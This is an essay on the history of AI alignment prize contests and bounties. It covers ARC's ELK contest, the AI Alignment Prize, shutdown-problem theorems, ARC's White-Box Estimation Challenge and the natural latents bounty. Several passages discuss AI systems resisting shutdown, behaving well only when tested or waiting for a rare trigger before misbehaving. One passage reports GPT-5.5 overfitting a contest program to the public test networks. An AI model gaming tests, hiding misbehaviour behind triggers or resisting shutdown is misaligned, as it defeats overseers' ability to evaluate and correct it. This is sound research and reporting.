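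ARC first judged the entries that arrived before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, for which ARC paid $70,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he could not accept a prize because he was on ARC's board. Over the whole contest, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

ARC also gave $11,000 to four people who had suggested ideas before the contest. One of them, David Dalrymple, asked ARC to pass on a quarter of his $5,000 to Scott Viteri. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier comment by Viteri.

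He calculated the quarter using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose the finished idea is worth 1, Dalrymple's contribution alone is worth ½, and Viteri's comment alone is worth nothing. Viteri then adds 0 if he comes first and ½ if he comes second, which averages to ¼. Dalrymple gets the remaining ¾. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

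### What ARC gained

ARC found some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples in the entries that it had not seen before, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. It sorted about 90% of them into fewer than twenty families, and admitted that it had underestimated how often people would propose the same ideas. The suggestions from before the contest had a more visible effect, because ARC worked out counterexamples to them and added these to the list that every entry had to handle.

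In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. ARC's next paper was about how to formalize the presumption of independence, the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC called this an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Its goal was the same, but it had moved from comparing training methods to looking for a mathematical definition.

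Besides seeking solutions to the problem, the contest was meant to find potential researchers for ARC, which then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky wrote that this was its main purpose. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 207*, Xu thought a promising newcomer might have a degree in mathematics or computer science, understand the question in 10 to 20 hours, and produce a plausible answer in another 10.

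If a typical entry took that long, the 197 proposals took two or three years of full-time work in total. One entrant spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed unproductive, but was glad to have learned some basics of modern machine learning.

At least one winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, but he was already a researcher at OpenAI when he entered, so the contest probably did not discover him. Other winners were also familiar names, including Abram Demski, who had worked on logical uncertainty for years, and James Payor, whose lemma about cooperation Critch published a year later. The contest may have encouraged many beginners who won nothing, but a list of winners would not show that.

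### The AI Alignment Prize and its falling entries

Before founding ARC, Christiano paid for a contest for ideas called the AI Alignment Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it from late 2017 to the end of 2018. Slepnev was the LessWrong contributor whose draft led to the paper on cooperating programs. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* that they paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000 because the first round went so well.

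Entries then fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. It gives the total paid as $50,000, but its figures for the individual rounds add up to $60,000. In *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were ending the contest because fewer people were taking part each time.

In the comments, readers offered several explanations. Slepnev thought the first rounds had benefited from novelty. Some readers had been put off by the polish of the winning entries. Others complained that the money was going to people who would have done the work anyway. One reader could not find a winner without either a full-time position in alignment or financial support to work on it. A winner replied that he had developed his entry in his spare time, five to ten hours a week, while doing research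 on molecule design and finishing his coursework.

Another reader thought it reasonable to reward established researchers at first. The reader argued that a prize works by changing people's medium-term plans, so organisers should promise to keep it going and not expect newcomers to beat the best current work within six months. But Slepnev doubted that anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and he did not enjoy running a project that was not growing.

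The clearest sign that the prize produced something new is Vanessa Kosoy's essay on her learning-theoretic agenda, which won $7,500 in the third round. In the comments on the last round, she wrote that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems. The essay explained why certain theorems would be worth proving, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev valued it because it gave her reasons concretely enough for others to disagree with them. Researchers were still publishing papers on the agenda in 2025.

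### Two theorems from the AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards were a contest for ideas on two informal problems, corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 submissions and seven main prizes, the largest worth $16,000.

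Elliott Thornley won that prize. His entry already contained the version of the shutdown problem that he published in 2024, about an agent with a shutdown button, and two theorems more general than the 2015 theorems of Nate Soares and colleagues. Roughly, his theorems show that under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.

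Thornley then looked for a condition to drop. He proposed agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, even when one of the options becomes slightly better.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility result. It concerns two conditions that seem reasonable for an agent that should pursue its goals without caring whether it is shut down:

1. If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score.
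2. If one action has a higher expected score than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions make shutdown more or less likely.

The second condition means that the agent will not give up any of its score to change the chance of a shutdown. Four actions with suitable numbers are enough to bring the conditions into conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
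|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

By the first condition, the agent prefers A to B and C to D. By the second, it prefers B to C and D to A, because the preferred option scores higher in both cases. These four preferences form a circle. Snyder shows that one can construct a similar conflict for any non-trivial way of scoring outcomes. Anyone who claims to have solved the shutdown problem must therefore say which of the two conditions their agent violates. Soares, who judged both entries, expected the result to be a useful tool for analysing proposals.

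Several other winning entries were closer to sketches. John Wentworth, another judge, praised one for an idea new to him but noted that it offered little technical development. A fourth prize went to useful but non-theoretical work in which researchers used language models to write tests of other language models.

| Contest | Entries | Money paid | Main lasting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | About 100 | $60,000 | Kosoy's research agenda and several influential essays |
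| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | $274,000 | A catalogue of proposals with counterexamples |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | About $66,000 | Thornley's theorems and Snyder's impossibility result |

The contest on eliciting latent knowledge paid out over four times as much as the AI Alignment Awards, but the only theorems among these results came from the Awards. Neither Thornley nor Snyder says in his summary whether the prize prompted the work, so the theorems might have appeared without it.

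Larger prizes for arguments about AI risk also had a modest effect. Open Philanthropy (2023), the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded first prizes of $50,000 each for essays that challenged its views on AI. When a reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) asked how much the essays had changed those views, the organiser Jason Schukraft replied that they had not collectively moved the judges "a ton".

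### Attention, theorems and the cost of judging

This history may suggest that idea contests attract attention and talent but usually don't produce theorems. ARC's contest fits that pattern well and the AI Alignment Awards don't, probably because the problems were different. Soares and colleagues had given the shutdown problem formal conditions in 2015, so Thornley and Snyder could ask which conditions were compatible and prove an answer. People who entered ARC's contest had a story and a list of counterexamples, but no axioms to build a proof on.

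These contests may instead fail because judging them uses up experts' time. Even an hour on each of ARC's 197 proposals would have taken one person about five working weeks, and ARC had two researchers. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes.

Some prize decisions were hard even in principle, because under the rules a prize could depend on whether ARC's counterexample to an entry was new. Several entrants proposed penalising reporters for using too much of the predictor's internal state, hoping that honest answers would need less of it. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out what is true. It had already used a counterexample with the same structure against a slightly different proposal, and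 was unsure whether this one counted as new.

Mowshowitz was also short of time. He promised to write up the lessons of the AI Alignment Prize within a month and asked readers to pester him if he did not. Readers reminded him several times, and one later asked whether the post had ever appeared.

Judging took so much time that organisers gave up or kept their contests small, but that does not explain why ARC's contest produced no solution. With unlimited time, the judges would have ranked the entries more fairly, and counterexamples would still have ruled them out. Some of the judging time was well spent, because finding a counterexample to a new proposal is itself research on the problem. If the aim is to attract talent, there may be more efficient ways to do so. In the discussion of the AI Alignment Prize, one participant concluded that beginners need small, regular rewards more than a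 competition for large ones, and suggested paying people to study and to mentor others. Another pointed out that mentors were already the scarcest resource in the field.

More recent prizes in alignment theory have been narrower. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for settling a single conjecture, and ARC has turned to bounties for algorithms and a contest with numerical scores. Scoring also lets researchers hand more of the work to AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed remedies for ten known alignment failures, using benchmarks to measure their progress. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge had no such benchmark. AI systems could now supply thousands of proposals for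 the vault, but each would still need a breaker, and someone to decide whether the breaker's case made sense.

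## ARC's narrower prizes: algorithm bounties and a scored contest

After its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, ARC tried to work out mathematically how a program could estimate a neural network's behaviour by reasoning about the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders could attempt some of the resulting problems without knowing anything about AI alignment. ARC offered small bounties for two of them in 2023 and opened a contest with $150,000 in prizes in 2026.

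### The matrix completion bounties

ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two problems about tables with missing entries. Suppose a table lists the correlations between three quantities, A, B and C. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A correlation of 0 is impossible because some weighted sum of the three quantities would then have a negative variance. Mathematicians call a symmetric table positive semidefinite if it never implies a negative variance.

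One problem was to decide quickly whether the blanks in a table can be filled in to make it positive semidefinite. The other was to fill in the blanks given a table A and some of the entries of AAᵀ, the product of A and its transpose, without calculating the whole product. A solution to this second problem always exists because AAᵀ is itself positive semidefinite.

ARC wanted a method whose running time grows roughly like n × m for a table with n rows and m known entries. Calculating m entries of AAᵀ takes about that long, because each entry is a sum of n products, so ARC was asking whether filling in the rest could take hardly any extra time. It would also pay for a proof that no such method exists, even if the proof relied on a hardness assumption from the literature.

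Nobody solved either problem in the three months allowed. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reports three awards of $500 for partial progress, including one to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem. Three months without a solution is weak evidence that a problem is hard, but it made ARC more confident that it had not overlooked something simple.

ARC had hoped for an estimator that would never imply a negative variance for any weighted sum. The bounty results, for which it paid $1,500, and a related impossibility result by Eric Neyman led it to settle for a weaker requirement. The estimator has to avoid a negative answer for a particular sum only if it is also given a proof that the sum's variance cannot be negative.

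### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the more concrete aim ARC chose that year. Suppose developers have a detector that labels each output of an AI system as catastrophic or harmless. They could search for inputs that lead to catastrophes and train the system to avoid causing them. But they would need to estimate how often catastrophes happen, even when they are far too rare to turn up in tests.

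ARC gives the example of a detector that raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold, each true for one input in a million. If the system's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ trials, while estimating each condition's probability separately would take about a million trials per condition, or three million in total.

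The answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An estimator therefore has to detect any such dependence in the network.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an algorithm that reads a network's weights can estimate anything about the network at least as well as random sampling can. If the network's output has variance σ², the average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of σ²/N. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, some algorithm achieves an error at most this large in about the time it takes to run the network N times.

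Besides the weights, the algorithm receives an "explanation", a description of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the weights. People don't need to understand it. In ARC's first version of the conjecture, the explanation could have contained the answer. ARC prevented this by requiring one explanation to work, on average, for many related questions chosen at random.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose it starts with a rough argument that the average output is 0, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm counts those 100 inputs as 1 and keeps 0 as its estimate for the rest, unless there is a structural reason to expect the same result elsewhere. This restriction matters if an AI system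 might behave well only when people are likely to be testing it.

ARC's main argument for the principle is that if a network's average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance would explain, something in the network's structure must cause the difference, and the explanation can describe it. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have almost no structure to exploit. It expects the same algorithms to do much better than sampling on trained networks.

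The general principle is not well-posed, since "mechanistic" has no definition. Its special cases are much closer to being well-posed, because anyone can measure two algorithms' errors and running times.

### From a conjecture to a score

ARC started with networks whose weights are random. Each layer of such a network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The problem is to find the average of each number in the last layer when the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

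The average after ReLU is easy to calculate for a single number that follows the standard bell curve. It is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In later layers, however, the numbers no longer follow bell curves exactly, and they depend on one another.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC use a method called cumulant propagation. It estimates each layer's cumulants (averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics of the same family) from those of the layer before. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice, and doesn't require running the network. The method breaks down as networks get deeper.

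To find better methods, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge on 28 May 2026. "White-box" means using a network's weights as well as its outputs. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, participants submit a program that reads a network's weights and predicts the averages in its last layer. AIcrowd compares the predictions with averages from a random sample of what participants worked out to be about a billion inputs.

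Software counted each program's arithmetic operations, so faster hardware was no advantage. In every round, the limit on operations was high enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Programs could use any method, including sampling. ARC encouraged participants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score.

A program's score is its average squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, and lower scores are better. The multiplier has a minimum so that inaccurate programs cannot win by using very little of the budget. With plain sampling, halving the number of inputs doubles the expected error but halves the multiplier, so the score stays the same. Participants could improve on that score only with a better method or a more efficient implementation.

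| Round | Network | Prize money | Reason for this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 layers of 256 numbers | None | Starting point |
| Phase 1 | 32 layers of 256 | $50,000 | ARC's methods did poorly on deep networks |
| Phase 2 | 16 layers of 1,024 | $100,000 | To make white-box methods more competitive |

### Sampling takes the lead

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be versions of ARC's own cumulant method combined with small trained networks. The greater depth announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) was meant to encourage more advanced white-box ideas. But AIcrowd acknowledges in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) that most of the best methods were variations of sampling.

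The fullest account comes from a participant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, who used language models to help summarise what other participants had published. The public leaderboard had at least 147 entries when Phase 1 ended. These were its main landmarks:

| Method | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| White-box estimates from averages and correlations, at best | About 9 |
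| Plain sampling | 6.5 |
| Best published entry, by Team Puffi | 0.91 |
| First place, method unpublished in mid-August | 0.18 |

The leading published entries used clever sampling. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Four participants or teams independently built the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions to replace random ones. In two dimensions, the same construction gives eight directions 45 degrees apart. The method still assumes that untested directions behave like the tested ones, an assumption ARC wanted to avoid.

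Many of these programs also used the weights to save computation, by leaving out parts of the network that almost always output zero. Team Puffi went further and used a white-box calculation of the ninth layer to correct its sampled answer, which reduced the error by about 18%.

Participants also improved on ARC's own algorithms. Another Team Puffi entry, a white-box method that used no sampling, had 77% less error at 32 layers than ARC's third-order cumulant method, but its error was still about eight times that of the method using evenly spread directions.

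The contest also produced theorems, although it didn't require any. Kellen Heraty proved that in a standard idealised model of these networks, no fixed set of 66,048 or fewer directions with non-negative weights can do more than about 0.02% better than the set participants had converged on. This rules out one line of improvement, but the result concerns sampling, and ARC was hoping for progress on white-box methods.

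### Loopholes and new rules

ARC had warned from the start that a program could cheat the software that counted operations. In Phase 1, programs could also do calculations outside this software, and AIcrowd counted the time those calculations took against them. A participant called mliston found that for one unusual operation the software counted multiplications but not additions, which roughly doubled the number of samples a program could use. mliston reported the bug and did not put forward the entry that used it.

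Through an audit by a second language model, another participant found that GPT-5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks. When AIcrowd recalculated the public scores in August, two entries disappeared from the top of the leaderboard. Their errors had been far smaller than any published method could explain, and jamesrahenry knew of no technical reason for them.

In Phase 2, AIcrowd required programs to do all their calculations through the counting software and banned outside numerical libraries. It allowed 0.4 seconds per network for other bookkeeping and cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10. For the final ranking, it planned to run one chosen program from each team on new networks, so that memorising the public ones would not help.

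The new network size also changed what the contest measured, since a white-box win in Phase 2 would be partly due to the choice of network. jamesrahenry compared a simple white-box method with plain sampling on networks of many sizes. The two were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 size, but in networks 1,024 wide the white-box method stayed more accurate to a depth of around 48 layers or more.

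Some participants still combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a technical report on one Phase 2 entry, describes a program that gives a white-box estimate three-quarters of the weight and sampling one-quarter. It reports a score about 25% better than its baseline. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and participants expected the winners to be announced on 15 November.

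### Tuning and insight

A score can reward people for adjusting numbers until something works. One participant found that multiplying the output of a simple white-box method by about 0.992 cut its error to roughly a third. On the Phase 1 networks, this matched ARC's third-order method with one five-hundredth of the computation. Two other participants arrived at nearly the same number, but nobody has derived it. The adjustment is useful for winning the contest, and why it works is a precise mathematical question, but the score doesn't reward anyone for answering it.

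Other gains came from storing numbers less precisely or multiplying tables more efficiently. These improve the score without revealing anything about how networks behave.

Competing on score also discouraged participants from sharing their ideas. According to an earlier version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none of them documented. Polymath's participants had to post their ideas to get credit for them, whereas contestants here could most safely stay ahead by keeping theirs private.

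ARC tried to correct for both problems with a separate prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the prize will go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding. Heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code written by language models are of less interest. Participants must submit a written account of their method and say how much they relied on language models.

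This prize seems to have encouraged publication, and some participants built on what others had shared. For example, pranay212 combined another team's way of skipping calculations with evenly spread directions and got a lower error than either team had published. But the prize also means that ARC again has to judge written work, including one report of 82 pages and another with a 115-page appendix. ARC planned to read the highest-scoring entries first.

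### Whether the mathematics leads to safety

Even a perfect method for random networks would be only a first step towards ARC's goal. ARC researcher Michael Winer described the rest of the plan in June 2026. ARC would watch a network during training, record each new structure as it appears, and use these records to improve its estimates. It would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe on realistic inputs and train the network to reduce that chance.

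David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from late 2023 to early 2025, thinks the whole plan has close to zero chance of succeeding. One of his objections is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For example, a network may learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which is just a fact about the world. A program searching for explanations could waste time on such facts.

He also points out that an AI system could wait for an extremely rare signal before misbehaving, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factorise. Random inputs would almost never contain those factors, so even a correct estimate of the risk would be practically zero, and training against that estimate would do nothing to remove the danger.

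According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually give the ambitious version of the plan a 10 to 20% chance of success. They accept that the obstacles are real but think they may be able to overcome them. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a useful explanation, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". As far as he can tell, nobody at ARC can explain in detail how to detect that a network is producing good-looking outputs for the wrong reasons.

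ARC starts with random networks because, it argues, training adds structure to the initial randomness without removing it. Researchers who cannot account for the random part may not be able to tell whether something important is hidden there. If even random networks prove too difficult, ARC would rather find out soon and abandon the project.

Some participants asked for a contest on trained networks, which are closer to the real goal. ARC replied that people could then train a predictor on many similar networks in advance, and that this predictor would be hard to beat with mechanistic methods. Such a contest would be easy to score, but the scores would reward training predictors rather than developing mechanistic methods.

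Other parts of the agenda suit outsiders better. Winer thinks academics could develop estimators for different kinds of network separately, since each field has models it already understands well. He thinks the most neglected part of the plan is working out what behaviour to train for. Doing that productively requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider alignment field, and he says few people have both.

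## The natural latents bounty, 2025 to 2026

Work on John Wentworth and David Lorell's conjecture about random and fixed summaries has come closer to a Polymath project than anything else in agent foundations. The conjecture is much more accessible to newcomers than ARC's plan, because anyone who knows basic information theory can start on it. Wentworth and Lorell posted it on LessWrong in April 2025 with a $500 bounty. Over the next sixteen months they announced a proof, two other researchers showed that it was wrong, and Lorell obtained a new proof with the help of language models and checked it in Lean. Readers then began lowering the constant in the theorem, much as Polymath8's participants had lowered the bound on prime gaps.

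### Concepts that two agents must share

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. The models make the same predictions, but each explains them with its own hidden variable, called a latent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. They want an answer that covers people, AI systems, and scientific concepts that must still apply when theories change.

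The agents observe two things, X and Y. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent explains everything X and Y have in common, so that once the latent is known, X gives no further information about Y. They call this condition mediation. They prove that Alice gets her guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that the latent can be worked out from X alone and also from Y alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

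Alice needs redundancy because Bob might use X itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation. He could also use Y, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X and also a function of Y. Redundancy is also enough, because if X and Y each determine Alice's latent, then it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent has to account for all of that.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is a good example. Measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of a distant one. An agent that can explain why distant chunks resemble each other must therefore have the temperature somewhere in its model, even if it uses a different name for it.

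In practice the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two results usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. *Natural Latents* puts the average uncertainty about one batch's result, after seeing the other batch, at about 0.06 bits. The approximate version of the theorem implies that any latent that explains the link between the batches must nearly determine which side comes up more often.

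### Noisy latents and fixed ones

The coin's bias explains that link completely, but no batch of flips reveals it exactly. If the bias is 0.6137, a thousand flips might suggest 0.61 but give almost no information about the last digits. A second batch would improve the estimate only a little. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias a stochastic natural latent because part of it remains random even given all the data. In a deterministic natural latent, each batch alone determines nearly the whole value.

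Stochastic natural latents are awkward to work with because they still meet the conditions when an unrelated coin toss is attached, so two agents' latents may differ in their noise. Deterministic natural latents are approximately unique apart from relabelling, as Wentworth and Lorell had shown in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. In the discussion of a later bounty, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, they explain that nearly every theorem in an earlier version of their paper had also needed the assumption that the two agents' latents influence each other only through the environment. Deterministic latents let them drop this assumption. Considering only deterministic latents risked excluding most real cases, but the conjecture was that they would lose almost nothing.

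Stating it precisely takes two standard quantities. I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that X reveals about Y, and H(Γ|X) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Γ that remain for someone who knows X. The bar means "given". A stochastic latent Λ has three errors:

- I(X;Y|Λ), the information that X and Y still share for someone who knows Λ
- I(Λ;X|Y), what X adds about Λ for someone who knows Y
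- I(Λ;Y|X), what Y adds about Λ for someone who knows X

A deterministic latent Γ has the errors I(X;Y|Γ), H(Γ|X) and H(Γ|Y). The last two are stricter than their stochastic counterparts because they include all the remaining uncertainty about Γ, whereas I(Λ;X|Y) includes only the uncertainty about Λ that seeing X would remove.

The conjecture is that a single constant C works for every pair X and Y with finitely many possible values:

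lowest possible I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × lowest possible [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

The original bounty compared the largest of the three errors instead of their total. The largest error is at least a third of the total, so if a constant works for one version, three times that constant works for the other.

### A fair bit and its noisy copy

Let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy of X that is flipped with probability 0.1. X and Y share about 0.531 bits of information, and knowing one leaves about 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The table compares three latents, with all figures in bits.

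| Latent | Shared information left over | Error given X | Error given Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant (deterministic) | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X (deterministic) | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| A noisy report (stochastic) | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.269 |

Two latents are always available, as Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. One is a constant, which is perfectly predictable but explains nothing, so its error is always I(X;Y). The other is a copy of X, which explains everything but can't be predicted with certainty from Y alone, so its error is always H(X|Y).

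When X and Y agree, the noisy report gives their common value 96% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it gives either value with equal probability. Its total is 0.269, compared with 0.469 for the copy, and no deterministic latent for this pair has a lower total than the copy. C must therefore be at least 0.469 ÷ 0.269, or about 1.75.

When the errors are exactly zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. If we draw a dot for every value of X and every value of Y, and join two dots when those values can occur together, the dots form separate clusters. Anyone who knows either X or Y knows which cluster the pair is in. If some stochastic latent has no errors, the cluster label has none either. But this argument fails with even a little noise. The bit and its noisy copy can occur in all four combinations, so there is only one cluster and its label is a useless constant.

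For the coin, the natural approach is to round the bias. Keeping more digits explains more of what the two batches share but makes the rounded bias harder to predict from one batch. A proof along these lines has to show that some cutoff keeps both kinds of error small for every distribution, not just for coins.

### The bounty and its first replies

Wentworth and Lorell posted the problem on 21 April 2025. They said a constant of 2 or 3 would be fine and that a much larger one would be a judgement call. A counterexample might earn part of the bounty, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything similar.

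On 6 May they offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture, that some deterministic latent always contains nearly everything that any redundant latent contains. This time they also said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps, to encourage people to share partial results. One reader found the problem attractive because solving it would take very little background and a single theorem, and because only a handful of people seemed to have worked on it, none for very long. The reader thought a random person on the internet might prove this sort of result.

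The replies to the first bounty resembled an early Polymath thread. One reader suggested grouping values of Λ that lead to similar predictions, worked out part of the argument, and left the rest for others because it looked like too much work. Another tried to build the deterministic latent from X and Y directly. Wentworth advised against this but later agreed he had been wrong. He also posted an inequality for bounding the error introduced by rounding, and offered to notify anyone who wanted to hear about further tricks.

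A third reader looked for difficult cases and found distributions where every deterministic latent they tried had a largest error more than five times that of the stochastic latent. Someone spotted a mistake in the accompanying explanation, and the reader corrected it and rechecked the numbers. Another latent reduced the factor to about 2.5 for the original example, but a random search easily found other distributions with factors above 5. These results are consistent with a constant near 2 for the total error, which would allow a factor of up to 6 for the largest error.

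A reader sketched a more serious objection to the stronger conjecture. The example uses a hundred independent pairs like the bit and its noisy copy. Copying X from any one pair gives a latent with an error of 0.469 bits, so if that much error is acceptable, there are a hundred acceptable latents. But a latent that simply combined them all would have an error of about 47 bits. The reader expected that there was no better way to combine them, but had not proved it.

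### A proof that lasted eight weeks

The people who posed the problem claimed their own bounty that August. Their proof depended on a lemma that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* on 21 August. The lemma is about discarding Λ and drawing a random replacement using only Y. Someone who knows Y then learns nothing more about the replacement from X, so one error is exactly zero. According to the lemma, the error for someone who knows X would grow by at most a factor of nine.

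The rest of the argument appeared a day later in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Wentworth and Lorell considered latents for which reducing any one error would increase another. They showed that if such a latent has one error equal to zero, merging certain values makes it deterministic without increasing any error. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

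Readers congratulated them, but Jeremy Gillen commented that the first part of the lemma "feels like magic" and made him rather suspicious. He and Alfred Harwood had been about to try for the bounty in a project at Dovetail Research, a small agent foundations group. They decided instead to study the proof and see whether they could improve its constant.

After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw. Their program had produced a counterexample to the lemma, and Gillen spent a full day looking for a rounding error before he began to doubt the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar examples in their own experiments and had also attributed them to rounding.

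In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the two explained the flaw in the proof. The proof first shrinks all the errors by replacing a variable with an uninformative constant most of the time. It then uses an approximation for nearly identical distributions, which requires the ratio of their probabilities to be close to 1. Shrinking the errors might turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.0002 and 0.0001, which makes the difference tiny but still leaves one twice the other.

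Wentworth and Lorell posted public updates as they checked the objection. By the third update, they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. Lorell helped strengthen the counterexamples until the ratio grew without limit, so the lemma could not be fixed by choosing a larger constant. The counterexamples refuted the step the posers had used to prove the conjecture, but not the conjecture itself.

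By then it was mid-October, and the false theorem had gone unrefuted for about eight weeks. In September, Wentworth and Lorell had posted *Natural Latents*, which they had rewritten around deterministic latents because of the theorem. The post now includes a note that the proof was wrong.

### Attempts at repair

One quick repair was to change how the errors are measured. On 31 October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma in which each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones. A reader suggested that the usual measure had failed because it gives hardly any weight to outcomes that are rare under the original distribution, but drawing a replacement for Λ can make those outcomes common. The Jensen–Shannon measure penalises differences in both directions. Lorell was unsure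 whether to adopt it for the whole theory because he and Wentworth had no independent reason to think it was the right one.

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture part-time. In January 2026 they reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had failed to prove it but were fairly sure it was true. The worst ratio they found between the best deterministic and stochastic totals was about 1.82 for pairs of bits and about 1.79 for variables with three possible values. Larger variables were hard to test because the search repeatedly got stuck on suboptimal latents.

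They came close to a proof for two fair bits. They found by experiment that the best stochastic latent in this case has the same form as the noisy report in the table, with a coin toss whenever the bits disagree. This form leaves one number to choose, and they used a computer algebra system to express its best value as a root of a sixth-degree polynomial. They then showed that any small change to the resulting latent makes it worse, but they did not rule out a very different latent that is better.

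They also hoped to prove the general case by comparing every stochastic latent with three simple deterministic ones: the constant, the copy of X and the copy of Y. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent's error were at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among these three. A reader showed that this cannot work in general, using a counterexample in which X and Y are long strings of random bits with the same first half and independent second halves. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but each of the three simple latents has an error as large as half the string's length.

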